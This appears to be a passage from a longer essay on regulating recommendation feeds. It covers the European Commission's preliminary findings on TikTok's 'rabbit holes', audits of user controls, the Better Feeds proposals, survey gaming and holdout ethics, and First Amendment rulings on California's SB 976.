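The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 address how TikTok's feed ranks videos. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission says the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It argues that such "rabbit holes" can damage mental health, especially in minors and vulnerable adults.

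Officials told reporters that they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the officials deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day". An official said that the harm comes from hundreds or thousands of similar videos in a row.

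A quality signal might not fix this, because it scores each video separately and each one might pass. The feed would need a rule that accounts for what it has already shown. TikTok has measures to diversify its feed, but the Commission considers them ineffective.

An example with invented numbers shows how engagement predictions can almost cancel a diversity rule. Suppose diet videos start with a score of 1 and everything else scores 0.5. For each diet video the user sees, the rule cuts the score of the next by 10%, so other topics take over after seven diet videos (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). But if each diet video the user watches also raises predicted interest in the next by 10%, the score changes by a factor of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 each time, and the user sees 69 diet videos before anything else ranks first.

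The Commission's other complaint is about user control. Martin reports that it found refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* says the Commission attributes this to the algorithm giving viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

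TikTok rejected these findings too. It called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see (AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026). TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before deciding. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine its provider up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

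By November the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaching the Act but had not fined it, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Politico's. But TikTok did settle the earlier case on advertising with binding commitments. The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommenders cause similar spirals.

### Watch time against stated wishes

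The Commission's view that watch time outweighs people's stated wishes seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' audit. In the audit, some accounts watched every cooking video to the end and then pressed "Not Interested". Their feeds showed 84% less cooking than those of accounts that only watched.

Both could be right, because bots and people press the button at very different rates. Suppose a feed raises a topic's score by 1 for each full view and lowers it by 5 for each press. A bot that watches 20 fitness videos and presses the button on all of them changes the score by 20 − 100 = −80. A person who watches 20 and presses the button on two changes it by 20 − 10 = +10, and so sees more fitness videos despite the presses. The score falls only if the person presses the button on more than four of the 20.

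Time may also explain some of the difference. Each stage of the audit lasted 200 videos, fewer than Ruth watches in an evening, whereas the Commission says that the button stops working "after a while". In the audit, the topic sometimes came back once the account resumed watching, which is consistent with what the Commission says. The topic may matter too, since cooking is easy for an algorithm to recognise, while sadness runs through videos on many subjects. Pressing the button on one sad video may therefore do little to the rest. TikTok could also have changed its algorithm between the two sets of tests.

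If each press of the button carries too little weight, TikTok should increase that weight. A more visible button would help more if people rarely press it because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press. The Commission asks for both changes, which is sensible given the uncertainty about which explanation is right.

Its proposal to disable viewing time is riskier. A skip is a very short viewing time, and in the audit skipping alone cut cooking videos by nearly half. If TikTok ignored viewing time, swiping past every video about self-harm would not change someone's feed, and they would have to find the button instead. The company could avoid this by treating a quick skip as a negative signal while giving no credit for long views. That would keep the protection and remove most of the reward for holding people's attention.

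Without watch time, the feed would depend on the few people who like, share and complain. The Commission's account of a spiral includes likes as well as views, so likes could still keep one going.

EU law gives users of very large platforms the option of a feed that isn't personalised, but an official said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. This is better evidence that users keep the default than that they want personalisation. Even users who want a personalised feed may not want hundreds of videos about dieting.

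### Legal findings and causal evidence

Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess or reduce a risk. It doesn't have to show that the feed made a particular person ill, or measure how much worse off the average user is. TikTok could therefore be in breach even if the average effect on wellbeing is close to zero. If spirals lowered the wellbeing of one user in 200 by one standard deviation, they would seriously harm five million people on a service with a billion users. The average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect it.

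A finding of breach gives little indication of how large the harm is. Officials told Politico that they concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. Analysing videos can establish that a feed repeats a theme, and psychiatrists can judge whether the theme is dangerous for vulnerable people, but neither shows how many people would be healthier with a different feed.

Court verdicts on a whole product also don't usually separate the effect of ranking from that of autoplay, notifications or messages from friends. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube. A civil jury decides whether the evidence about particular people and products is more convincing than the defence. Appeals won't isolate the effect of ranking either, because appeal courts mostly examine whether the trial applied the law correctly.

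Meta also faces many other lawsuits about addiction, and *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a New Mexico court's order against the company. How much an order matters for "time well spent" depends on its terms. An order to check users' ages, for example, would not change the ranking formula. Commission officials made a similar point about TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama, which they said did not go as deep into the recommendation system as their own case.

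### The "Better Feeds" proposals

The most detailed plan for turning "time well spent" into law comes from a working group of academics, campaigners and former platform staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. In *Better Feeds* (2025), Moehring, Cooper and colleagues object to the usual choice between today's feeds and chronological ones. Chronological feeds reward people who post constantly, and a ban on personalisation also rules out algorithms that would serve users well. (Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, is a member of the group, so its support for better ranking is not independent of his research.)

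Legislators have mostly chosen the approaches the group criticises. Between 2023 and 2024, legislators in 35 US states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their allies challenged many of those in court.

Moehring and colleagues propose three sets of duties for the United States:

- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the measures by which they judge their product teams.
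- **Choices and defaults.** Users could choose among several recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and platforms would have to honour users' stated preferences. Minors would get the long-term version by default. If a platform didn't know enough about what benefits minors, it would have to give them a feed that isn't personalised.
- **Holdouts.** Platforms would continuously keep some users on an older version for at least 12 months, publish the combined results, and let an independent auditor check them.

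For other countries, they would add a long-term default for adults, public samples of what people see, and measurement of harm to groups at particular risk.

The section on teams is a good idea, and most bills lack one. A weight in a formula is easy to change, but staff will keep changing it back if their bonuses depend on quarterly views. Publishing the measures that decide promotions would show outsiders the company's goal, which at Facebook they could learn only from leaks.

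The rule for minors may have an unintended effect. One platform found it very hard to make teenagers happier through ranking, and Moehring and colleagues would require evidence of long-term value before allowing personalisation. If a regulator applied that requirement strictly, most teenagers would get the fallback, a feed that ignores their behaviour. This would prevent spirals of personalised content, but the feed couldn't adapt to a girl recovering from an eating disorder who needs to see fewer diet videos than other people.

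### Can outsiders verify an objective?

Published weights can make a recommender seem more focused on time well spent than it is, because a prediction's influence also depends on how much it varies between videos. Suppose a company gives predicted clicks a weight of 1 and predicted "worth my time" survey answers a weight of 10. If its click predictions typically differ between videos by 0.10 and its survey predictions by only 0.005, clicks shift the score by 0.10 and survey answers by 0.05. Clicks then have twice the influence on the order despite having a tenth of the weight. An auditor would need to know how much each prediction varies and how accurate it is, as well as its weight.

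The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, has the same problem. Martin reports that it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Read literally, "solely" would let a company comply by adding a survey term too small to change the order of any videos. Regulators could close this loophole by asking how many of the top videos would change if the company removed the term.

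Regulators can also test how a recommender behaves without examining its formula. A Commission official said that its testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Kaplan and colleagues' audit used accounts that watched a topic while objecting to it. Such accounts can show which signal affects recommendations more, whatever objective the company claims. The Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms can't recognise its tests and behave differently during them. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outside researchers to work out why the Commission and the audit disagree about "Not Interested".

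Holdouts measure results rather than intentions, but only the effects of changes made since the holdout began. Suppose a feed already leaves people 0.10 standard deviations worse off than a good feed would, and a year of changes widens the gap to 0.11. The holdout would show a difference of 0.01, and the company could truthfully report that its changes had done almost no harm. To learn how good the feed is, the company would need another group whose feed is designed for long-term value or is not personalised.

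### Can a company game a survey measure?

Once a law depends on a survey, a company can improve the answers without improving the feed, most simply by choosing when to ask. Suppose someone sees 100 videos, immediately swipes past 40 and watches the other 60. They would call 10% of the skipped videos and 70% of the watched ones worth their time. If the company asks about a random selection of all 100, 46% of the answers will be favourable. If it asks only about videos the person watched for several seconds, 70% will be.

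Some companies already ask people about a video after they have watched it, because they can then judge it better. The regulator should therefore not treat a late question as evidence of cheating. But it should not compare a 70% result from late questions with a 46% result from earlier ones, or accept a rise that follows a change in timing as evidence of improvement.

A company that had to report whether users approved of their evening on its app would have a reason to ask them at eleven at night instead of at breakfast, if they were more likely to approve then. A survey of current users also leaves out people who were unhappy enough to delete the app.

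An auditor can prevent most of this by setting the question, timing and sample before the year begins, and by following up with everyone the company assigned to each group, including people who left. The company should also use one question to train its ranking and keep another for the audit. A system trained to get a "yes" to one question may recommend videos that please people briefly, and those videos would be less likely to get a "yes" to a question about last month's use. People may still give the answers they think are respectable, no matter when the company asks.

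### Who goes without the safety change?

Withholding a change from a control group becomes a serious ethical problem when the change is meant to protect people. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2022 after TikTok's feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. In August 2026, US senators demanded an explanation from TikTok.

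We can't tell from one case whether the changes would have saved him. If the Commission is right that TikTok's diversity measures barely work, and these changes were similar, they might have made little difference. TikTok's experiment exposed some users to a known risk, but it may also be the only large randomised test of the changes. By comparing the users who got the changes with those who didn't, TikTok could provide better evidence than anyone else.

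A control group of that size was probably far larger than the company needed to measure average wellbeing. To detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, it would need survey answers from about 39,000 people in each group. If only 1% answered, the control group would need 3.9 million people, or 0.4% of a billion users. Measuring rare events such as suicide attempts would require many more people, but few would think it acceptable to withhold a likely protection from millions of teenagers to do so.

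A law based on Moehring and colleagues' plan should exclude changes if the company has good reason to think they protect people from serious harm, or let the company end the holdout early when evidence of harm appears. The auditor would have to approve each exclusion, because a company could otherwise call any change a safety change to avoid having it measured. If the company doubts that a safety change works, it could introduce the change to users in random order over several weeks, which would protect everyone fairly soon and still allow a short comparison.

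### Free speech and the duty to rank differently

In the United States, any law on ranking must comply with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to control speech. California's SB 976 has passed an early First Amendment test. The law bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", personalised feeds built from past behaviour, without verifiable parental consent. It also turns off personalisation by default for minors and limits their default feed to an hour a day. From 2027, companies will have to assess whether each user is a minor.

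Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend key parts of the law. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused, because he thought they were unlikely to win their free-speech challenge. His decision does not settle that challenge.

The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects a platform's choices about which content to allow. Davila accepted that moderation can express a view, as when a company makes a moral judgement by banning self-harm videos. But he reasoned that a feed shows somebody cat videos because an algorithm predicts that they will watch, which does not require anyone at the company to think that cats are good. Stanciuc quotes him as calling such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

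The distinction works for a feed ranked purely by predicted engagement, but most large feeds also use other criteria. Facebook's staff debated how many points an angry reaction deserved, and many platforms lower the rank of clickbait or toxic posts. Those are judgements about what people should see. By Davila's reasoning, a formula that includes many such judgements has a stronger claim to protection than one that includes none.

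His argument is awkward for supporters of time well spent. It helps a state that wants to forbid engagement-based personalisation for children, but it gives much less help to a state that wants to require ranking by long-term value, because that state would be telling companies which judgements to make. A company might also add editorial terms to its formula to gain protection. Moehring and colleagues seem to have anticipated part of the difficulty. They wrote their main proposals with US law in mind, and they limit their recommendation of a long-term default for adults to other countries.

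The argument about mirrors doesn't settle whether the state may require a company to publish its weights. Such a rule doesn't change the feed, but it compels the company to say something.

SB 976 could also block feeds that optimise for time well spent. A system that predicts whether a teenager will call a video worth their time usually learns from that teenager's past behaviour, so the ban would probably cover it too unless a parent consented. The law gives companies little reason to build such a system for minors, because the required default feed can't use one.

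The one-hour limit avoids many of these difficulties. An auditor can check it without knowing the formula, and nobody has to decide which videos are worthwhile. It also limits the length of the session, which is what Ruth regretted. But it applies equally to cooking lessons and celebrity clips, and it can't stop a teenager from spending the next hour on another app.
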